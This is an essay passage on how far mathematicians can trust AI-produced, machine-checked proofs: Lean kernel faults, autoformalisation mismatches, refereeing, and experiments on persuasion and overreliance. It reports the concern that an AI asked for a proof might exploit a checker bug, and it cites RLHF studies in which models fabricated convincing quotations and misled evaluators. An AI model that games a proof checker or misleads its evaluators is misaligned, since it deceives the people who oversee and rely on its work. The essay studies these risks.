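The fourth question leaves out faults in the kernels themselves. In the summer of 2026, people found about as many faults in Lean's kernel within weeks as Hales had once estimated for a leading system over 15 to 20 years. The release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, list five recently fixed faults that could have let the kernel accept a false theorem, and a sixth that possibly could have. Two of the five faults affected people who followed the recommended procedure with Comparator, unless they also ran an external checker.

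Patrick Hulin found one of the five with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July, according to the notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, and triples it and adds one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's file, which was not a valid proof, because of a fault in the kernel.

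On 28 July, three days after the file appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day. This timetable comes from *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) by De Moura, who created Lean and is the chief architect of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it.

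The file had also passed nanoda, the main external checker, in a version that was a week out of date. The two programs had unrelated faults, and the file relied on both to pass. The nanoda fault had been reported and fixed shortly before, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the file.

Hales's numerical argument for using several checkers depends on their failures being independent accidents. Those failures are no longer independent if someone deliberately looks for faults and combines one from each checker. De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps because a false proof has to get past two different programs, but only if users keep both up to date.

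Paulson (2026), who helped develop the proof assistant Isabelle, is less convinced. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on 30 July, he wrote that he did not know of any case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. He would prefer smaller kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types. Systems such as HOL Light instead construct these types from a few axioms, so a mistake in the construction cannot lead to a contradiction.

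Some evidence on the other side appeared two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel with an AI system that specialises in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them and that the developers have fixed them. Nobody had used these mistakes to pass off a false theorem, so they aren't quite the case that Paulson asked for, but a second program would have made them harmless. Paulson's point about size stands, though it is of limited use to someone who wants to check an existing Lean proof.

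The Lean developers responded by proving a kernel correct, as others had done for SAT checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes this kernel, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from sets. If set theory is consistent, this rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to share a bug.

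This is somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. Claude also worked on both con-leche and the Riemann proof. A suspicious reader may therefore want to give more weight to nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately.

In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner attributes the sudden run of faults to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs. People also worried that an AI system, when asked for a proof, might look for a bug instead. Breitner has not seen one try this in Lean unless told to.

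### The written proof

All four questions are about the code. Most mathematicians read the paper instead, and it can be wrong even when the accompanying Lean proof is right.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show with a small example that Lean can accept the formal version of a written proof that is wrong. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof, which relies on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

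In autoformalisation, an AI system drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop tests whether the draft still follows the written argument. If the written argument has an error, the system can only succeed by departing from that argument.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) uses as its main example OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the paper, about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. OpenAI announced it on 8 September 2026. The theorem is that a smooth external force can drive a fluid so that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. It does not cover the case without such a force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.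 Later in September, mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page written version, and part of their task was to confirm that the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim.

Bastounis and colleagues ask instead whether the Lean proof matches the written proof, and give two places where it doesn't. One is a lemma that bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation. The written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from, but the Lean code needs m + 5, so the written lemma is stronger than the one Lean checked.

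The difference comes from a sum over all pairs of whole numbers k. The terms shrink like 1/|k|³ in the paper and like 1/|k|⁴ in the Lean code. Both sums are finite, because in two dimensions any exponent above 2 is enough, so the paper's version looks right. The Lean version requires one more derivative, which doesn't affect the theorem because the function there has derivatives of every order. But someone who wanted to use the lemma elsewhere, for a function with only m + 4 derivatives, could not cite the Lean proof.

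The other mismatch is more substantial. For one step, Lean checked a different argument from the paper's. To show that two solutions are the same, the paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The bound in the Lean code contains an extra quantity, and neither bound follows easily from the other. The paper also cites a known theorem about certain operators, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about them.

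Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. They conclude that the paper needs the same refereeing as any other. This conclusion is compatible with Buzzard's four questions, none of which is about the written proof.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can do this for all programs. The result concerns the worst cases, so we can infer little from it about any particular paper. In practice, ChatGPT described each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in just over three minutes when asked about the relevant passage, but the three mathematicians took much longer to confirm them by hand.

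Alpöge's release avoided the problem because it had no written proof that the Lean code could fail to match. Fukui argues that in such cases the work of referees shifts to choosing the formal statement beforehand and understanding afterwards why the theorem is true. For the Riemann hypothesis, the work of understanding has barely begun. One early guide for human readers is 265 pages long and reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

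## Why do mathematicians accept results they have not checked?

Mathematicians who accept a machine-certified result are relying on programs that, in most cases, other people ran. This is less of a break with custom than it seems, because mathematicians have long built on theorems whose proofs they never read, and the referees of those proofs often did not check every step either.

### What referees and readers check

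Refereeing is a fairly recent way of deciding what to believe. According to Fukui, the Royal Society in London began to commission written reports in the 1830s, and its first two referees disagreed. *Nature* did not require reports on every paper until 1973.

The sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen studied how mathematics journals use referees, drawing on 95 interviews with editors and more than 100 referee reports and other letters. Editors usually collect quick opinions on whether a result is important before anyone checks whether it is correct. They acknowledged that refereeing can't guarantee correctness but valued it for adding some certainty. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson was harsher, writing in 2008 that, in his opinion, most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines make the author, not the journal, primarily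 responsible for correctness.

It is hard to measure how well referees catch errors. Joseph Grcar found in 2013 that mathematicians publish very few corrections, but that published mathematics is not notably freer of error than other fields. A low correction rate alone could mean few errors or few people looking for them. Benedikt Löwe has shown that measuring how often referees agree doesn't help, since two referees who skim a paper and trust its author will agree.

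Referees sometimes find errors that everyone else missed. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor took a year to repair. But this case was unusual, because the result was among the most important in decades, the referee was exceptionally well qualified, and the whole profession was watching.

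Readers check less than referees do. Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments in a study published in 2014. The mathematicians reported that they commonly read published proofs to gain insight, not to check them, and that they commonly rely on the reputation of the author and the journal. They described refereeing as a very different activity. These are self-reports, but unflattering ones, which makes them easier to believe. If they are accurate, a referee may be the only person who reads a given proof to find mistakes.

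Some proofs are not checked even by a reviewer. In 2026 Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer didn't look for an error and instead advised Fukui to formalise the argument in Lean. The reviewer explained that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake, and that few number theorists would agree to search for it.

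Fukui did so with AI coding agents, but could not complete one step. The manuscript had relied on certain expressions not being squares of polynomials, but the argument needed them never to take square values. These conditions differ because, for example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, yet at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. The reviewer had relied on the record of earlier attempts, without checking anything, and had been right. Lean did not find the mistake by itself, but using it required Fukui to state the missing claim as a separate assumption.

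### What a name adds

*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), by Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, reports three experiments on whether reputation changes how mathematicians judge an argument. Undergraduates and research mathematicians rated how persuasive they found mathematical arguments. Some saw an argument with an expert mathematician's name attached, and others saw the same argument without a name. In one of the arguments, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers reasoned that the decimal expansion of π contains a million sevens in a row, because its digits behave as if they were random and an infinite random sequence will almost certainly contain any given block. Nobody had proved that π contains such a run.

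In some situations, both students and researchers found an argument more persuasive when it had an expert's name on it. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggest that the name matters only when readers are already unsure of the argument's status. This is sensible, because someone who can see that a short proof works learns nothing more from knowing who wrote it, while someone judging a plausible argument with gaps can reasonably ask whether an expert would have noticed a fatal one. Their explanation also suggests that names should matter most for long proofs that nobody has time to read, but the experiments did not test this, since participants rated arguments short enough to read in one sitting.

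Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, came to distrust this kind of reliance. Years after publication, he discovered that one of his major papers relied on a false lemma and that the main claim of another, from 1989, was false. He concluded that the errors had survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail, and he spent his last years working on foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

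Mathematicians often assume that if a proof contained a major error, someone would have spotted it by now. Tanswell and Berg mention the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's term for this, "coverage-supported justification". This reasoning is sound only if people are actually looking for errors. Suppose that 20 specialists use a lemma and each has a 10 percent chance of checking it. The chance that nobody checks is about 12 percent. If each specialist's chance of checking falls to 1 percent because they assume the others have done it, the chance that nobody checks rises to about 82 percent. An outsider who sees only that 20 specialists use the lemma cannot tell the two cases apart.

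Mathematicians can now accept a result they have not checked because it reportedly has a Lean proof, where they used to rely on a trusted name. Henry Yuen works on parallel repetition, which concerns how fast the chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls as the number of copies grows. In 2016 Yuen proved a bound for players who share entangled particles and left a stronger bound as an open problem, which OpenAI then produced a proof of. Yuen is the specialist best placed to referee that proof, but had been too busy to look at it. Yuen nevertheless writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, "I presume the proof is correct", and mentions that there is supposedly a Lean formalisation.

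A carefully written paper used to be good evidence that someone had understood the argument, because it was hard to write one without understanding it. AI has weakened that evidence. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) describe how one of them gave a journal a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent author and came to suspect that AI had written all of it. He had no particular doubt that the results were correct, but he could no longer infer from the text what the author had done. The same text, with the same theorems, is evidence that a person engaged with the argument only if a person wrote it.

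### Is running a program an experiment?

Since 1979, when Thomas Tymoczko wrote about the four colour theorem, philosophers have argued over what kind of reason a computer gives for believing a theorem. Tymoczko held that a mathematician can know a theorem by proof only if they can survey the proof, meaning grasp and verify it as a whole. Nobody can survey the case analysis that Appel and Haken left to a computer. Mathematicians believe the four colour theorem because a program ran and reported success, which Tymoczko considered empirical evidence, like a laboratory result. He concluded that they know the theorem partly from experience.

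Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that long hand calculations also rest on an empirical belief that the people who did them made no mistakes. The original proof of the four colour theorem supports them, since its known small errors were in the part done by hand. Tymoczko's standard would also exclude the classification of the finite simple groups. Its proof takes up thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and no referee ever read all of it. Tanswell and Berg point out that even mathematicians who worked on the proof believe it contains many errors, but expect experts to be able to fix them all without new ideas.

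Tymoczko was right that trusting a program involves trusting that certain physical events took place, but so does trusting a long human proof. The practical question for both is how likely an undetected failure is.

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge rejected the claim that knowledge of a theorem accepted on someone else's word is empirical. He argued that when a colleague tells you a theorem, you need your ears to receive the message, but what you hear is not your evidence for the theorem. Burge holds that people are entitled to accept an intelligible statement presented as true unless they have a reason to doubt it, because intelligibility is a sign of a rational source. He extended this argument to computers, so that someone who relies on a program's result can know a theorem in the same way as someone who relies on a competent colleague.

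Burge wrote when intelligible mathematics almost always came from someone who could reason. A language model can write fluent but invalid arguments, so fluency alone is now poor evidence of validity. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey agree with Burge about Appel and Haken, whose program automated steps that people already knew how to do. Nobody can explain a large neural network's answer in this way, so they think its output alone does not provide the same kind of knowledge. But if a proof checker that automates human ways of checking accepts the output, people can again know the theorem by reasoning alone, even if the network is opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to survey.

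This argument is the philosophical version of the rule that nobody needs to trust a solver once its certificate has passed a check. On this view, mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they can't rely in the same way on the papers in OpenAI's October release that came without Lean code. The argument assumes that the checker works and that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

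Under Kenny Easwaran's 2009 criterion, a proof is transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced of its conclusion just by considering each step in its text. He wanted to explain why mathematicians don't count a randomised test as a proof, even when the chance of a wrong answer is far smaller than the chance of an error in an ordinary paper.

The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number is probably prime. To test 2047, it raises a smaller number, called the base, to the power 1023 and divides the result by 2047. The base passes if the remainder is 1 or 2046. Every base passes if the number being tested is prime, but at most a quarter pass if it is composite. A composite number therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing with ten randomly chosen bases.

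Suppose someone tests whether 2047 is prime and reports that ten bases, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1024, all passed. A reader can confirm every one, but 2047 is 23 × 89. The bases all pass because 2¹¹ is 2048, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2047, and the test's exponent, 1023, is a multiple of 11. The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the bases were chosen at random. The report can't show that, so the reader has to take the author's word for it. Pratt's certificates for prime numbers don't have this weakness, because their validity doesn't depend on how the author found them.

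A Lean proof meets only half of Easwaran's test. It doesn't depend on the author's honesty or on how anyone found it, so it is as self-contained as Cole's two factors. But no expert will be convinced by considering each step of a 17-million-line proof. Most disagreements about such proofs are about which half of the test matters more.

### The dispute of 2026

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it, and become more confident in the theorem as it survives. The three concluded that formal verification could not create the same confidence in computer programs, because nobody wants to read or discuss the proofs it produces.

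Two later cases fit their account well. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal, but mathematicians accepted it after several teams had spent years working through it. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, and they thought no small change could repair it. A committee that excluded Mochizuki approved the proof for his own institute's journal, which published it in 2021, but the wider community has not accepted it.

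In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the old argument to OpenAI's October release, which they call "industrial pollution". They raise three objections, which they label specification, regress and utility.

The specification problem is whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Euler's formula states that the vertices, minus the edges, plus the faces of a solid come to 2. Euler gave an argument for it in about 1750, but a cube with a cubical hole inside has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the total is 4. Mathematicians needed a century of counterexamples to find the right definition of a polyhedron. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to make similar mistakes and then prove the wrong statement flawlessly.

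Fukui agrees about where the danger lies but is more hopeful, because the real refereeing now takes place when people write the formal statement, and for the Riemann hypothesis they did so before the proof existed. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version depended on the value that Lean gives the zeta function at s = 1. Had that value been zero, the formal statement would have been trivially false. Loeffler and Stoll worked out that it is about −0.98. Few results get such careful attention in advance. Fukui admits that this arrangement suits famous problems that an existing library can express, and that most mathematics does not fit that description.

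Regress is the question of who checks the checker. DeMillo and Lipton list everything they think a reader of a Lean proof must trust, starting with the AI model's reasoning and its translation into Lean. Neither belongs on the list, since the kernel checks what the model wrote. The kernel, the compiler and the operating system do belong, and the faults people found in the summer of 2026 show that the worry is justified. DeMillo and Lipton are less convincing when they say that the external checker nanoda accepted the false Collatz proof because of "shared architectural blind spots". The postmortem by Lean's creator traced the error to an unrelated fault in an out-of-date copy of nanoda.

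They also fear that one undetected false lemma could spread through everything built on it, since any statement can be proved from a contradiction. That could happen, but after repairing a kernel, people can recheck all the old formal proofs and see which ones fail. Even for the Riemann proof, this can take only minutes. Nobody can recheck a century of journals this way after discovering that a trusted author made a mistake.

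Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, makes a milder version of the same objection in Proofs and Prompts. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and would not claim to know they are true before studying them. He borrows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's idea that a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Lean can do the skeptic's checking, but then the person learns nothing from it. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will soon see why that is impossible. A message that Lean had accepted the theorem would be just as reliable, but it would not show the reader why it is true.

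A person who runs the check on a proof relies on instruments, much as a chemist does. "Appeal to authority" better describes a person who only reads that the proof passed. Even then the authority is unusual, because a stranger with a large enough computer can rerun the check and contradict it.

Even if the statement is right and the checker is perfect, a machine-checked proof can still be criticized as not useful. DeMillo and Lipton say that a verified but unreadable proof transmits a single bit, verified or not verified. Mathematicians want methods that they can take from one problem and use on another. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede make the related point that proofs have traditionally been things people can understand and share, which is how they give someone a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. This is compatible with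 Duede's work with Davey, because one can know from a checked output that a theorem is true and still lack what mathematicians have meant by a proof.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that a proof can be valuable without being formally correct, since some failed proofs have taught mathematicians a great deal, and that correctness alone does not make a proof valuable. They draw on Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that rules on the truth of any mathematical statement. Rav thought such an oracle would end mathematics, because mathematicians develop their concepts and methods while searching for proofs. Jeremy Avigad defends the more common view that judging a proof correct is, in effect, judging that a formal derivation exists. Avigad is explaining what makes a theorem justified, while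 Weatherall and Wolfson are asking what makes a proof worth having, so they disagree less than it seems.

This suggests that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has so far given mathematicians less than they hoped for, though it is no reason to doubt the hypothesis. Still, just knowing that the hypothesis is true can be very useful. Many papers prove results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then so is this", and those conclusions now hold without the "if". DeMillo and Lipton reply that no one systematically goes through the literature deleting such conditions, and that the interesting mathematics in those papers was valid either way. The methods were valid either way, but someone who needs one of the conclusions can now use it.

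In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that mathematicians would not come to believe a theorem through formal verification. They were wrong, at least for the Riemann hypothesis. But acceptance was still social, because people wrote the definitions, built several checkers, argued over the tests and compared results. Fukui concludes that the 1979 paper was right about the social process but did not foresee its outcome.

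DeMillo and Lipton also challenge AI companies to pick one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone to explain the result and answer questions from the floor. This would show whether anyone at the company understands the argument, but it is a poor way to find errors. They acknowledge that the society accepts all reasonable abstracts without vouching for them. They accuse OpenAI of evading accountability by publishing on GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study and drew on its recommendations for the release.

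### A public check and a committee

Mathematicians accepted two of the largest AI results of November 2026 in different ways. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge released everything at once, and dozens of strangers ran the checks. One of them was Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal and might otherwise have chosen referees for the result.

The other result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the basis of physicists' account of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have calculated with the quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas (2026) explains in *Axioms for physical reasoning* that theoretical physicists trust most results without a rigorous proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had a proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter particles. It gave the material to five experts: Michael Douglas, David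 Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They had not expected or asked for it, and they decided to check it before letting anyone else see it.

On 3 November the committee reported that it was comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof with the standard ones. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that mathematicians were pressing for publication, and that the committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week, with 1,147 pages of written proof to come later. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the committee announced the release on 9 November, with part of the material still missing.

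Because of the delay, specialists who might have found a problem in OpenAI's proof could only repeat the announcement. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) reviews decades of work on the problem, including a long series of papers by Tadeusz Bałaban on which OpenAI's construction partly builds. It mentions the new proof only in a footnote, as announced by OpenAI but not yet public.

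But the committee's fourth statement, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports a problem that no kernel could have found. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. It writes that, for a problem like this, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

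The two routes differ mostly because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, while nobody had prepared one for Yang–Mills theory. Strangers could therefore use a comparison program to check whether the Riemann proof was of the right theorem. Someone who only ran the checkers on the Yang–Mills proof in late October would have correctly reported that Lean accepted it, but the theorem it proved was not quite the one OpenAI had announced. Recognizing this took people who know what physicists mean by the theory.

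The comparison did not require secrecy, though, since five experts can compare definitions just as well while others look at the same files. Until the release, readers who could not judge the comparison had to trust those five people. The committee argues that a short, fixed delay lets people see a result together with an account of what it does and does not establish. That is a reasonable aim, because an early misreading is hard to correct. But the committee conceded that a group should not set such a policy for itself, and it promised not to delay any more releases until physicists have discussed the question openly.

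A public check happens only if someone wants to run it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis attracted dozens of volunteers within a day, but Buzzard noted in Xena that the Lean code in OpenAI's October release had still not been systematically tested after five weeks. Fukui argues that people's willingness to run a check also depends on who the author is. The kernel would have returned the same result if an unknown person had posted the Riemann proof, but it is far from clear that as many people would have checked it.

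On 25 November the committee released all its remaining OpenAI material with a list of known problems, and labeled each item as unassessed. Jaffe, a member of the committee, had proposed something similar in 1993, when he and Frank Quinn suggested that mathematicians clearly label speculative results to distinguish them from proved ones. Michael Atiyah and others objected to the proposal's authoritarian tone.

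## What persuades people who cannot follow the mathematics?

A reader who cannot follow a proof has to judge it by something else, such as the author's name, the look of the text or a report that a computer has checked it. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on such cues, but few involve mathematics. In most of the experiments, people judged research abstracts, answers to questions about a text, computer programs or mazes, so the results may not carry over to proofs.

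### A meaningless equation

While moving from pure mathematics to social science, Eriksson came to suspect that many researchers are too much in awe of mathematics. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012) with 200 American adults from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks, who all reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each participant read two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

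One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that presented an equation as a model of "sequential effects". Eriksson had adapted the sentence from a paper on reaction times, and neither abstract otherwise mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

On average, people rated an abstract 4.7 points higher when it contained the equation. The 95 percent ranges in the table follow from Eriksson's means and standard deviations.

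| Field of degree | People | Average advantage | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| all | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The equation did not impress people with technical degrees, although the range does not rule out a small effect. The medical group is too small to support any conclusion. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training makes the difference, but the groups also differ in other ways that the experiment could not separate from training. No replication seems to have been published.

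Rating a paper higher because it contains an equation is partly reasonable. If good papers in a field contain mathematical models more often than bad ones, an equation is weak evidence of quality even to someone who cannot read it. But anyone can add an equation, so it stops being evidence once authors know that equations raise ratings.

Other technical-looking additions have had similar effects. Eriksson cites a 2008 experiment in which Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found those explanations more satisfying, while neuroscientists found them no better or even worse. Experts can also be misled. According to *VArify* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking AI answers about food science, Li and colleagues found that experts in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks, could trust wrong AI answers too much when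 helpful-looking diagrams came with them. Mathematicians, too, sometimes find an argument more persuasive when it has an expert's name on it.

A certificate is meaningful, but someone who cannot check it is in much the same position as Eriksson's participants. Both can see the technical material but have to guess what it is worth.

### Training on approval

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters sometimes mistake a convincing wrong answer for a right one, this training rewards the model for being convincing.

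Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect on people. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For the reading task, they hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Evaluators saw a passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which was right. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. Each task used 250 questions, and participants judged outputs from before and after RLHF.

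The reading model had two versions, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. The table's last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
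| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but the evaluators approved more of them. An error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than tossing a coin when there are two possible answers. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on earlier ones, so laziness does not explain these results.

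The trained reading model fabricated more plausible quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which were usually few and simple. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

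In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and concluded that major bugs had made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They repeated one experiment with the bugs corrected and found no evidence for the original claims. In a version on the forum LessWrong, they add that they do not dispute the general argument that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. The evaluators' error rates still show how often people with little time misjudged those particular outputs, but the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary training produces such outputs.

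*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some separate evidence on that claim. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48 percent. On one benchmark, the training also substantially increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These figures measure ratings and wording, not how many readers came to believe something false.

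### When checking is cheap enough

Researchers call it overreliance when a person accepts an AI's wrong answer. Many hoped that explanations would reduce overreliance, because people would notice bad ones. In most experiments explanations did not reduce it, and in some they increased it.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh effort against benefit when they choose whether to do a task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, which takes no effort. In a simplified version of the argument, the AI is wrong with probability q, an uncaught error does harm L, and a check that catches every error takes effort c, measured in the same units as L. Checking is then worthwhile only if c is less than q × L. An explanation that takes as long to check as the task takes to do leaves c unchanged.

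Five studies tested this with mazes, using 731 people in total, with some people's data used in more than one study. Participants had to say which of four exits could be reached from the start. They had advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone were. In some conditions the AI also showed a path to the exit it suggested. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

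| What varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, and whether the path was highlighted | 340 | highlighting reduced overreliance in 50 × 50 mazes, with no clear effect in smaller ones |
| Path highlighted or written out as "left, up, right" | 340 | more overreliance with the written path |
| How obvious the illegal step was | 286 | no overreliance among the 15 people whose path turned blue after crossing a wall |
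| Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| Value that people placed on explanations | 76 | higher for harder mazes and for clearer explanations |

The second study is the most useful for thinking about certificates. The highlighted path and the written path contained the same information, but the written one did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. Participants had to trace the written directions through the maze, which took too much effort. The fourth study is consistent with the inequality. If the AI errs one time in five, a perfect check is worth about 10 cents per maze with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller one.

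Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compare a highlighted path through a maze to a certificate for an NP problem, because finding the path takes a long search but checking it takes one pass. As with a certificate, a legal path proves that the answer is "yes", the exit can be reached, but a path that crosses a wall does not prove "no", because another path might work.

Fok and Weld also list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask when a person with an AI did better than either alone. The team did better in all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough without any explanation. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and one of the five successes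 is the maze experiment.

Later work with chatbots mostly fits the account. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, and people also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can look up a source, and they can notice a contradiction without expertise, but checking a fluent explanation can take as much knowledge as answering the question.

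But people can still rely too much on a machine's answer when they have a way to check it. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 percent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet overreliance persisted. Some asked the chatbot to confirm its own answer. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

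*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that 38 percent of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, and 51 percent said they do so selectively. Those who did not verify mostly seemed to lack the necessary knowledge. Some said they checked only when an answer seemed strange. This is reasonable on familiar subjects, but it works badly for a proof in an unfamiliar field, because false steps look no stranger than true ones.

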